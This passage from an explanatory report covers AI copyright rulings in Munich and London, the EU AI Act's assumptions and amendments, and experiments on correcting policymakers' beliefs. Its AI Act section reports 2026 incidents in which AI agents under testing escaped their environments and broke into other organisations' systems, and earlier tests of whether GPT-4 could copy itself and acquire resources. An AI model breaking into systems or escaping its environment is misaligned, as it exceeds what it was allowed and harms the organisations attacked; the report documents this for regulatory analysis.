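OpenAI relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court held that this exception covers copies developers make to prepare training data, but not works that remain in the finished model. It also held OpenAI liable for the chatbot's answers. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA lost only its claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

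The MP3 comparison is imperfect. An MP3 file is made to reproduce one recording and does so every time, whereas OpenAI tries to prevent its models from reproducing their training data, and the results vary. These differences in purpose and reliability do not show that the lyrics are absent from the model. Nor does the fact that the model has to calculate its output, since an MP3 player does too. The harder cases are works that only a specialist with full access to the weights could extract. German legal scholars disagree about whether those count as copies, but the court did not have to decide because ordinary questions had been enough to extract the lyrics.

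### Who explained the technology to the courts

Neither court seems to have used a neutral expert, and American judges seldom appoint one either. In London, Getty called Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, and Stability called Brox, of the University of Freiburg. The two wrote a joint statement of what they agreed on. Smith then asked them to list their remaining disagreements, and the list mostly showed further agreement. Lawyers cross-examined both during a twelve-day trial. Near the end, again at Smith's request, the experts wrote a joint primer on the technology, which she used in her judgment.

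This gave the court much of what a neutral expert would have provided. But Stability's lawyers had not shown Brox some evidence that might have been relevant to his opinions. Smith accepted Getty's complaint about this but found that the omission had not affected Brox's evidence.

The Munich court held one hearing. It based its account of the technology on the parties' written arguments and on research papers that GEMA submitted. The judgment opens with a long description of language models, in which the court admits that researchers do not fully understand what each layer of a network does. Unlike the judges in the Loomis case, which involved a secret formula, the Munich judges could compare the chatbot's answers with the printed lyrics.

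That comparison left one technical dispute open. Several of the chatbot's answers mixed real lyrics with invented ones. GEMA said that the complete lyrics were in the model and that the errors came from a later step, in which a program chooses words partly at random. OpenAI denied that its technology had such a separate step. An expert could have tested GEMA's explanation by reducing the randomness or by reading the probabilities for each word. LG München I said that users with programming access could do both, but it reported no such test for the nine lyrics.

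### Why the courts reached different answers

The courts reached different conclusions mostly because the parties argued different cases. GEMA argued that the model contained the lyrics, and it produced examples. There was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's photographs, and Getty said it was not claiming that the model contained copies, so Smith could hardly have found that it did.

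The law mattered too, mainly because the training had taken place abroad. Otherwise, Getty could have sued over the copying that everyone agreed happened during training. But the two courts may be closer on the main legal question than their results suggest. Smith held that a model must have contained a copy to be an infringing copy, and the Munich court found that OpenAI's models did contain copies. If Getty had proved that Stable Diffusion had memorised a photograph, Smith's reasoning would not obviously have protected Stability.

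The difference between pictures and lyrics probably had some effect. A short lyric takes up little space, and many websites carry the same words. However, the London experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images "nearly identical" to ones in its training data, so image models can memorise too.

Misunderstanding how models store material therefore seems to explain little of the difference between the two rulings. Both courts took evidence about how the models worked, and Smith refused to rely on the lawyers' everyday analogies. Some sentences in the judgments are easier to call overconfident than the decisions themselves.

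### Statements that went beyond the evidence

Smith wrote that the finished Stable Diffusion neither stores nor reproduces any of Getty's copyright works and never has. The experts had agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixels of billions of images, and Brox had shown that the weights could not hold the whole dataset. Neither point rules out a few memorised photographs, and according to the primer, networks can use some of their weights to memorise. Smith discussed this evidence herself, and her sentence is defensible as a ruling on the case before her, because Getty had not alleged otherwise. As a general statement about the model, however, it treats a lack of evidence that the model stores any of the works as proof that it stores none.

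Later readers can easily make the same mistake by citing the case as authority that AI models contain no copies. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a law firm's commentary, avoids this by noting that Getty never said the model stored its works. Smith had also warned that she could decide only the "diminished" case that remained.

The Munich court wrote that the models had taken over the lyrics "vollständig" (completely), but the answers it had seen did not show that. For five songs, they contained large parts of the text. For the other four, the court identified only a verse, a chorus or a few lines as accurate, and the passage from "Männer" was 15 words long. GEMA may have been right that the missing words were still in the weights, but nobody had measured this. The error probably did not affect the result, because copying part of a lyric can also infringe copyright.

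The Munich court also refused GEMA's request to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, saying that it had no doubts about how to interpret the relevant rules. GEMA had asked for the referral partly because a Hungarian court had already sent the EU court a similar question with an imprecise account of the technology. Yet elsewhere in the judgment, the Munich judges acknowledged that the highest courts had not settled the scope of those rules and that no clear majority view had emerged. Judges can be sure of their own reading while knowing that others disagree, and a court at this level does not have to refer a case. But a referral could have given the EU court a better description of the technology.

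### The Suno ruling and the appeals

GEMA won a second case in Munich on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose AI model generates songs. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the case concerned six well-known works, including "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin" and "Forever Young". Suno did not dispute that it had trained version 3 of its model on them. The court again found that the model had memorised the works and reproduced them in response to fairly simple prompts, and that the data mining exception did not apply.

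This suggests that memorisation is not limited to text, although a listener can recognise a melody even when the model does not reproduce a recording exactly. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that GEMA brought the case before the same chamber of the court, so it supports the first ruling's legal reasoning less than a decision from another chamber would.

The court went further than before by claiming jurisdiction over training in the United States. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that it did so on a basis available only to collecting societies such as GEMA. Getty had no such basis in London. CMS, another law firm, says the Suno judgment is not yet final.

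OpenAI's case was pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich in September 2026, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. That court could ask for the measurements that the first judges decided without. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright. That opinion concerns a model's output, which is easier to check than its contents.

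Getty was due to argue its appeal in London in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Smith had given it permission to appeal on a point of law, the meaning of "infringing copy", which the appeal judges can decide without finding out whether Stable Diffusion has memorised any photographs.

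## The EU AI Act and its assumptions about AI

The courts in Munich and London dealt with AI models that companies had already trained. The European Union's lawmakers had a harder task with the AI Act, because the technology changed while they were writing it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a final text in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024.

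The drafts contain three assumptions about AI. The first is that every AI product has an intended purpose, which determines how risky it is. The second is that the AI models that took the most computation to train are the riskiest. The third is that risk begins when a product reaches the market.

### Grading risk by purpose

The first draft, the European Commission's *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), defined an AI product's intended purpose as the use its provider specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. It sorted products by use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classing others as high-risk. Providers had to test and document high-risk products before selling them. These included safety parts for machinery and medical devices, as well as products for listed tasks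 in eight areas, such as hiring, education and policing. Most other products faced few or no new duties. The Stanford HAI briefing *The European Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) described the proposal as a plan to regulate "high-risk" uses.

This approach suits a product with one job. If a program ranks job applicants, its maker knows who could suffer from a mistake and can check whether it treats men and women differently. The drafters expected some people to ignore the instructions, so they told providers to plan for foreseeable misuse. But a large language model can rank applicants, write software or explain a medical test, and its developer may have had none of these uses in mind. The draft gave regulators no way to grade the risk of such a model.

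The Commission asked for advice before it proposed the Act. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) reproduces the Commission's account of this process. In 2018 the Commission set up a group of 52 experts, who received more than 500 comments on their draft ethics guidelines. A public consultation in 2020 drew 1,215 responses. Most respondents favoured rules based on risk, and the Commission understood them to want risk judged sector by sector and case by case.

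The advice was based on much the same view of AI as the draft, so it could do little to correct that view. The expert group described the AI then in use as narrow, meaning each product could do only one or a few tasks. That was a fair description in 2019, and the group also advised the Commission to keep less predictable long-term developments in mind. In May 2020, about two weeks before the consultation closed, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks without retraining. The Commission had almost eleven months to take account of it before publishing the draft, though few people outside the field had used such a model by then.

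### How general-purpose models led to a rewrite

The Council noticed the gap within months. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed that general-purpose AI should fall under the Act only when someone gave it a purpose that the Act covered. This would have placed the duties on companies that adapted a model, although they often could not inspect how the developer had trained it. France, which took over as chair in 2022, drafted duties for the developers instead.

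The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council wanted some of the requirements for high-risk AI to apply to general-purpose AI that people could use in high-risk products, but left the details to the Commission. It also exempted developers whose instructions ruled out every high-risk use. That exemption preserved the original assumption, because developers could still limit their duties by stating a purpose.

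In June 2023 Parliament went further and proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", regardless of how the models were used. France, Germany and Italy objected that November and asked for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European AI companies. The compromise was a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines by the wide range of tasks they can perform. Developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* describes how such models made regulators reconsider which parties, from developer to user, should be responsible.

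The lawmakers corrected their first assumption before the Act took effect, but the timing was lucky. If they had finished the Act in the summer of 2022, they would have needed a new law to make the correction.

The lawmakers also kept intended purpose as a criterion for the high-risk categories. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, says that whether a product has a safety function depends on its purpose "as determined by the provider". Yet in the same regulation the lawmakers also judged products by what they can do. It bans AI products that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including some whose makers never intended this use. A product falls under the ban if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce these images and its provider lacks adequate safeguards.

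### Measuring risk by computation

General-purpose models have no single purpose, so lawmakers needed another way to identify the riskiest. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). That presumption puts the model in the systemic-risk category.

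Developers can estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimated total is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. In 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that help developers estimate their own figures, according to the law firm BCLP.

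| AI model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Relative to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33 percent |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380 percent |

Training computation was a sensible measure to choose in 2023. Models trained with more computation had generally been more capable, and a developer can calculate the amount before training starts. Probably only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were above the threshold when the lawmakers reached their deal. The exact threshold was still a guess, and an American executive order two months earlier had set a general reporting threshold ten times as high.

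More efficient training soon weakened the link between computation and capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in December 2024 that its V3 model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is partly why its training took only a third of the computation specified by the Act's threshold. The threshold also came to cover models that were no longer exceptional. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than thirty models above it.

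A second change was the growth of computation at the time of use. Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from a model the size of V3 takes 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 500, or 3.7 × 10^13 operations. If the model first writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about sixty times as much. The answer is often better, but the training total stays the same. The Act's total includes computation that improves a model before release, such as fine-tuning, so it covers the extra training that teaches a model to reason but not the computation used for reasoning after release.

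### How the threshold can change

The lawmakers expected that the threshold would need updating. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can do this without a new law, but Parliament and the Council each have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

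The Commission may also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the threshold, but they may argue that it poses no such risk. WilmerHale (2025), another law firm, lists other evidence the Commission may consider, such as the quality of the training data, the model's test results and its reach in the EU market.

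The American rules on recombinant DNA were also easy to revise, but in that case biologists who wanted looser rules supplied the evidence for changing them. An AI developer whose model falls below the threshold has no reason to tell the Commission that the threshold is too high. The July 2026 amendments gave lawmakers an obvious opportunity to reconsider the threshold, but they did not mention it in any of the 47 recitals explaining those amendments.

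### AI models that had not reached the market

The third assumption comes from the law on ordinary products. An unfinished toaster is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the factory, so product safety rules mostly apply from the point of sale. The AI Act likewise excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service (quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). This exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". A separate clause excludes models that exist only for scientific research. Under the recitals, a product must comply with the law if research leads to its release.

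In the summer of 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, left companies' test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and in September Google reported a similar incident with its Gemini model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model", which no customer had ever used, played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face breach.

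Some lawyers think the exemption puts such incidents outside the Act because they happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a product "for its intended purpose" outside the laboratory, and presumably nobody intended these agents to enter other companies' systems.

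The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that developers' duties to manage systemic risk last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. This position predates the incidents, since Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) described it a year earlier. The Commission also told the news service MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argued to MLex that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent is operating in the outside world.

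The Commission's reading looks easier to defend for a model that a company has also released than for one it uses only in research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that developers use for research before placing them on the market. But a company may use an unreleased model for much more than research, for example to write its software, and that could amount to putting the model into service. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the Act would cover internal use, along with the objections to them, so lawyers had noticed the problem at least seven months before the Hugging Face disclosure.

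Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad. He also rejected the assumption behind it, saying the risk arises when the technology becomes available, not when a company offers it to the public.

### The Commission's inquiries and its powers

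The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters). On 2 August, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which had applied to new models for a year. According to The Next Web, the office can now demand to evaluate a model and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

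By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the incidents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests in October. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who said, more cautiously, that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

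According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. It could then examine how the companies prepared, but they could still argue that the exemption covers the research itself. Reporting duties are also uncertain. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an earlier incident, in May. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

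Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and can do little more than impose fines. He appears to be mistaken, since Soares and The Next Web both report that the office can seek to restrict a model, and Soares adds that it can ask for a withdrawal or recall. But these remedies are for products on sale, and withdrawing a model from the market does nothing if the company never sold it and keeps running it on its own computers.

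While the AI Office was gaining these powers, lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act. The July 2026 amendments moved the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the amendments left the August 2026 enforcement powers in place. So the system of intended purposes, the core of the 2021 proposal, has mostly not taken effect, while the chapter that lawmakers added late in the negotiations is in force.

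To explain the postponement, the European Union pointed out that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The lawmakers had been too optimistic about how fast standards bodies and governments would work, which is a different mistake from misunderstanding AI.

### Whether the lawmakers were overconfident

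The Commission spent about three years gathering advice and published its reasoning, and so did much of what the US Senate failed to do before voting for the Communications Decency Act. This makes it harder to argue that Commission officials were too sure of themselves to consult anyone.

The Act's use of intended purpose has another plausible explanation. European law already used the idea to regulate medical devices and machinery, so officials had a template. The EU also passed the Act mainly under its power to harmonise the rules of its internal market, which encourages lawmakers to write about products and sales. Officials may have adopted both assumptions because the legal tools were familiar, without being especially certain that AI fitted them. They still relied on a lay model taken from older products, but borrowing a model shows less certainty than insisting on it after a warning,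 and lawmakers did change the text when general-purpose AI became hard to ignore.

The computation threshold best supports the defence that EU lawmakers knew their rules would age, because they gave the Commission the job of updating it. The Commission can also amend the list of high-risk uses. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning", and argues that this makes it less stable for the companies that have to follow it.

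The defence is weaker for the research exemption, which the Commission cannot amend by itself. The EU's treaties let lawmakers delegate changes only to "non-essential" parts of a law, and the scope of the Act is surely essential, so they could not have given the Commission the power to rewrite the exemption even if they had expected it to fail. The lack of that power therefore does not show that lawmakers were surer of the exemption than of the parts the Commission can amend.

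The lawmakers could have written the Act's exemption for research and testing before release more narrowly, and they had some warning. In March 2023, nine months before the final deal, OpenAI described how outside testers had checked whether an early version of GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. The testers found that it could not do so effectively, but their work shows that some specialists already took seriously what a model might do before its release. The lawmakers may have considered this risk remote, or cared more about sparing researchers paperwork. Without a record of how likely they thought it was, nobody can say that they were overconfident.

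Clearer evidence of certainty came in September 2026, when a Commission spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. At the time, the Commission had not decided whether the Act covered the tests that had gone wrong. This could be overprecision, but a spokesperson defending a new law has good reason to sound sure.

### Whether laws should anticipate technology at all

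In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson, an American law professor, argues that legislators cannot gather the scattered and changing knowledge that detailed technology rules require, and he rejects the search for better predictions. He says that such rules last too long because agencies find them laborious to update, and that large companies help to write them in ways that burden smaller rivals. He cites a Mississippi law requiring social media sites to verify ages, which led Bluesky, a small network, to withdraw from the state. Dickinson would rely mainly on long-standing general law, such as the rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, and let courts apply it to new cases. He thinks any new law should be "rare, modest, and general".

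The AI Act gives this argument some support. The 2021 draft was out of date before it became law, and companies have had to plan for duties on high-risk systems while the dates and details kept changing. Dickinson's position also does not require anyone to guess what AI models will be able to do.

But general law also rests on assumptions. Breaking into a computer is already a crime, but the offence usually requires intent, and the companies may not have intended what their agents did. Gori points out that EU law lets a manufacturer defend itself against a compensation claim by arguing that a product left its control against its will. A court would have to decide whether that defence suits an AI agent, just as the Munich judges had to decide whether an old definition of copying suits an AI model's weights. Leaving the question to courts delays an answer until someone has been harmed, and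 the judges may have less technical help than the Commission.

Dickinson's objection applies most strongly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which required lawmakers to predict where AI would be dangerous. It applies less to the duties to evaluate powerful models and report serious incidents, because these depend much less on predicting how AI will develop, and regulators can learn from the results. But these duties apply only to models that the Act covers, and the exemption for testing makes it unclear whether the Act covers some of the models that regulators most need to learn about.

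## Experiments in correcting what policymakers believe

EU lawmakers rewrote parts of the AI Act as the technology changed, but nobody can say which reports or arguments changed their minds. Experiments are better at answering that kind of question, because researchers give information or training to randomly chosen officials and compare them with officials who did not get it. The answer still depends on what the researchers measure, since officials' beliefs can become more accurate without the officials becoming less confident in them, and neither change necessarily affects how they vote.

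### Legislators and the cost of bills

In *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, Adam Zelizer, Patricia Kirkland and Elizabeth Dorssom gave legislators expert research on what policy proposals would cost. The legislators' estimates became more accurate and matched their positions on the proposals more closely. But the legislators had started out about as badly informed as a large sample of the public, and they learned and reasoned no better than the public.

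However, legislators did seem to have accurate beliefs about bills by the time they voted on them. The three researchers credit the legislature's institutions and procedures, partly because legislators had no advantage in knowledge or learning that could explain the accuracy. Another possibility is that the bills that reach a vote are the ones whose costs are easiest to understand.

Their tests measured legislators' accuracy and how they judged proposals, but not how sure they felt. The result may also depend on the subject. American legislatures usually have staff who estimate what bills will cost, and those staff have a good chance of correcting a member's mistake about money. Since Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, a member's mistake about how an AI model works has been less likely to be corrected.

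Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) asked officials and members of the public about a range of facts that the parties dispute. The officials were consistently more accurate, but Democratic and Republican officials disagreed about the facts as much as Democrats and Republicans in the public did.

### Findings that a party would rather not hear

Nathan Lee, one of the researchers behind that comparison, also ran a survey experiment with local and state policymakers across the United States. He showed them expert findings on needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified crops, and rent control. Evidence in favour of needle exchanges is awkward for many Republicans, while evidence against crop bans and rent control is awkward for many Democrats. Policymakers shifted both their beliefs and their policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

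That is encouraging, but the officials were answering a survey, where changing one's mind has no consequences. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, studied real legislative work by giving randomly chosen state legislators research on pending bills. The research persuaded legislators who were already likely to support a bill, but not its likely opponents, so the two sides moved further apart. The experiment measured support for the bills, not whether the legislators' beliefs became more accurate.

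The two results are compatible. A legislator may accept a finding and still oppose the bill because of its cost, its sponsor or constituents' views. Partisan beliefs can also change. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) reports a survey experiment with 534 state legislators. Correcting their beliefs about the other party's voters reduced their own support for undemocratic practices.

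A briefing can also affect people who did not attend it. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Zelizer described experiments in which briefings made both the legislators who attended and their office mates more likely to cosponsor a bill. The same programme covered Christian Fong's study of members of Congress who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. Their usual cosponsors began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. Good briefings are more valuable because one well-informed member can inform several others. But office mates may find it hard to tell whether a colleague understands a technology or only sounds as if she does, so a confident mistake could spread in the same way.

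### Brazilian mayors and research findings

The best evidence that research can change what governments do comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments at conferences for municipal officials, one on officials' beliefs and one on policy.

The first experiment involved 764 officials, almost half of them mayors. They estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of a trial, which they could buy with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further if the trial was large. They paid no attention to whether the trial took place in a rich or poor country. About a quarter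 did not change their estimates.

This experiment measured officials' beliefs only minutes after they read the result. Officials also gave a single best guess, not a range, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone became more or less certain, even if their guesses became more accurate.

In the second experiment, the researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and left 937 others uninvited. A presenter explained how researchers evaluate a policy and what trials of such letters had found. Between 15 and 24 months later, staff in the municipalities reported whether they were sending reminder letters. In the uninvited group, 32 percent were. A mayor's attendance raised the likelihood that the municipality was sending letters by 10 percentage points.

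Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised adoption by only about 4 points (0.38 × 10). Younger mayors and those with degrees were more likely to attend. Nobody recorded how confident the mayors were beforehand, but a mayor who feels sure about tax policy has less reason to spend 45 minutes of a conference hearing about it. A voluntary briefing for legislators would have the same weakness.

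Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that something other than the evidence may have persuaded the mayors. Some may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, or might have followed a recommendation without evidence just as readily. But both the mayors and their tax officials still had a higher opinion of the letters more than a year later, which supports the researchers' view that the evidence mattered. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, which makes them a much easier case than a technology on which a mayor has already taken a public position.

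### How officials weigh uncertain evidence

Very few of these experiments measured confidence directly. Vivalt and Coville (2023) did in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, which studied 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants first gave their best guess of how much a programme would raise school enrolment. They then spread probabilities over a range of possible effects, with a narrower spread indicating greater confidence.

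Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more confident in their estimates, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Their optimism may have been reasonable, because their average guesses resembled the results of 36 real studies of cash payments to families. Vivalt and Coville suggest that policymakers may have been right as a group about the range of likely effects while each was too sure of their own estimate, which would be overprecision.

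Participants then saw invented results from new studies and gave their probabilities again. The researchers compared these answers with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine an old belief with new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = old variance ÷ (old variance + study variance)

Variance measures uncertainty, so k is large when the official was unsure or the study was precise. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a study then finds a rise of 1 point. The table shows what the official should conclude if the study is precise (a standard error of 1 point) or imprecise (2 points).

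| | Weight on the study (k) | New estimate | Width of the 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise study | 0.5 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Imprecise study | 0.2 | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |

An official who ignores how precise studies are will give an imprecise study as much weight as a precise one. The official will then move too far towards the imprecise study's result and be too sure of the new estimate, so evidence can create overconfidence even in someone who is willing to learn.

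Vivalt and Coville found signs of this error. They also found that participants gave more weight to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. The researchers calculated that, with both biases, a typical participant who read six studies would expect an effect of 4.5 points when the correct estimate was 4.1. The participant's 95 percent range would be 2.2 points wide when it should have been 3.2.

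These figures depend on a model of noisy answers. Only 55 percent of the revised estimates had moved by an amount that Bayes' rule could produce. The neglect of uncertainty was statistically significant in only one of the three main tests. The evidence for a bias towards good news was clearer, but Hjort and colleagues looked for this bias among Brazilian officials and did not find it. Policymakers and researchers did not differ significantly in either bias, so the policymakers' greater certainty probably came from what they had read or seen earlier.

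Participants also had to divide a small amount of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw imprecise results gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. They therefore took uncertainty into account when dividing the money, even if they gave it too little weight in their estimates.

People gave more weight to a study's precision when they saw the number of participants than when they saw the equivalent margin of error. The Brazilian officials also responded to the size of a trial. An adviser who wants a committee to be cautious about a test of an AI model might therefore do better to say that the test used 40 examples than to give a confidence interval.

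### Training officials to judge evidence

In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) taught officials to judge evidence for themselves. The participants were about 200 new civil servants at an elite academy in Pakistan who had passed a competitive exam, though the paper calls them deputy ministers. A lottery gave some of them *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to the statistics of cause and effect, and the others a self-help book. Both groups wrote two essays of about 1,500 words on their book, watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed it in a workshop. The work counted towards their grades.

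About six months after getting the books, the officials chose between deworming schoolchildren and building school computer labs. The researchers suggested the labs to everyone, so that officials would not choose deworming to please them. The officials then read a summary of a trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13 percent up to twenty years later, and chose again. Among those trained in statistics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent. Only those who had expected an effect smaller than 13 percent changed their choice. The self-help group did not respond this way, and some of its members moved their estimates away from the trial's result.

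The training also made officials willing to spend more public money on randomised trials and less on studies that show only a correlation. Their demand for advice from senior bureaucrats did not change. In conference slides with the same title, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) reported that, a year after the training, trained officials were twice as likely in their real work to recommend funding for policies backed by a trial, and recommended three times as much money.

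These effects are very large, and there are reasons for caution. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered their hypotheses in December 2022, more than a year after the first results had appeared. Researchers normally register a trial beforehand so that they cannot later pick the outcomes that worked. A second experiment, with 230 tax officers, might settle some of the doubts. It was meant to test whether training helps people tell good evidence from bad. Half of the officers were to read about a randomised trial of tax reminders and the other half about a weaker study. The analysis was still pending in January 2023.

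The Pakistani experiment measured attitudes and policy choice well, but not whether officials' confidence matched the evidence. Some officials changed their policy choice after reading about one trial, and specialists disagree about the size of deworming's long-term benefits. An official who has learned to trust randomised trials may be right to move towards such a result but still become too sure of it.

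The Inter-American Development Bank offers lighter training to many more people. About 25,000 people enrolled in its online course on biases in decision-making between 2020 and 2023. The bank randomly chose who took a test before the course and who took it afterwards (Rojas Méndez and Scartascini, 2025, *How Can Behavioral Economics Training Improve Policymakers Decisions*). *Debiasing policymakers. The role of behavioral economics training* (Rojas and Scartascini, 2025) reports a gain of 0.6 standard deviations, and *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026) reports a gain of 0.87 on a seven-question test.

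People who dropped out could not take the test at the end, so the group tested then may have contained keener students, although comparisons of the same people before and after gave similar results. The test covered reasoning puzzles and knowledge of behavioural economics, so a higher score does not show that officials make better decisions at work or notice when they are too sure. Rojas and Scartascini call for research on how quickly the gains fade.

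### Asking people to explain a policy

Another approach is to ask people to explain a policy, without giving them new information. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and three colleagues tested for the illusion of explanatory depth in politics. They asked members of the American public how well they understood policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and how strongly they supported or opposed them. Participants then had to explain step by step how a policy would work. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for a position did not moderate it. In a further experiment, people who had explained a policy were less willing to donate to a group that shared their view than people who had listed reasons.

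In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three replications, with more than 1,000 participants in total, of experiments that asked people to explain how a policy works. People again said they understood a policy less well after trying to explain it, but their positions were no more moderate. The exercise had looked like an ideal remedy for overconfident lawmakers, because it needs no expert and takes a few minutes.

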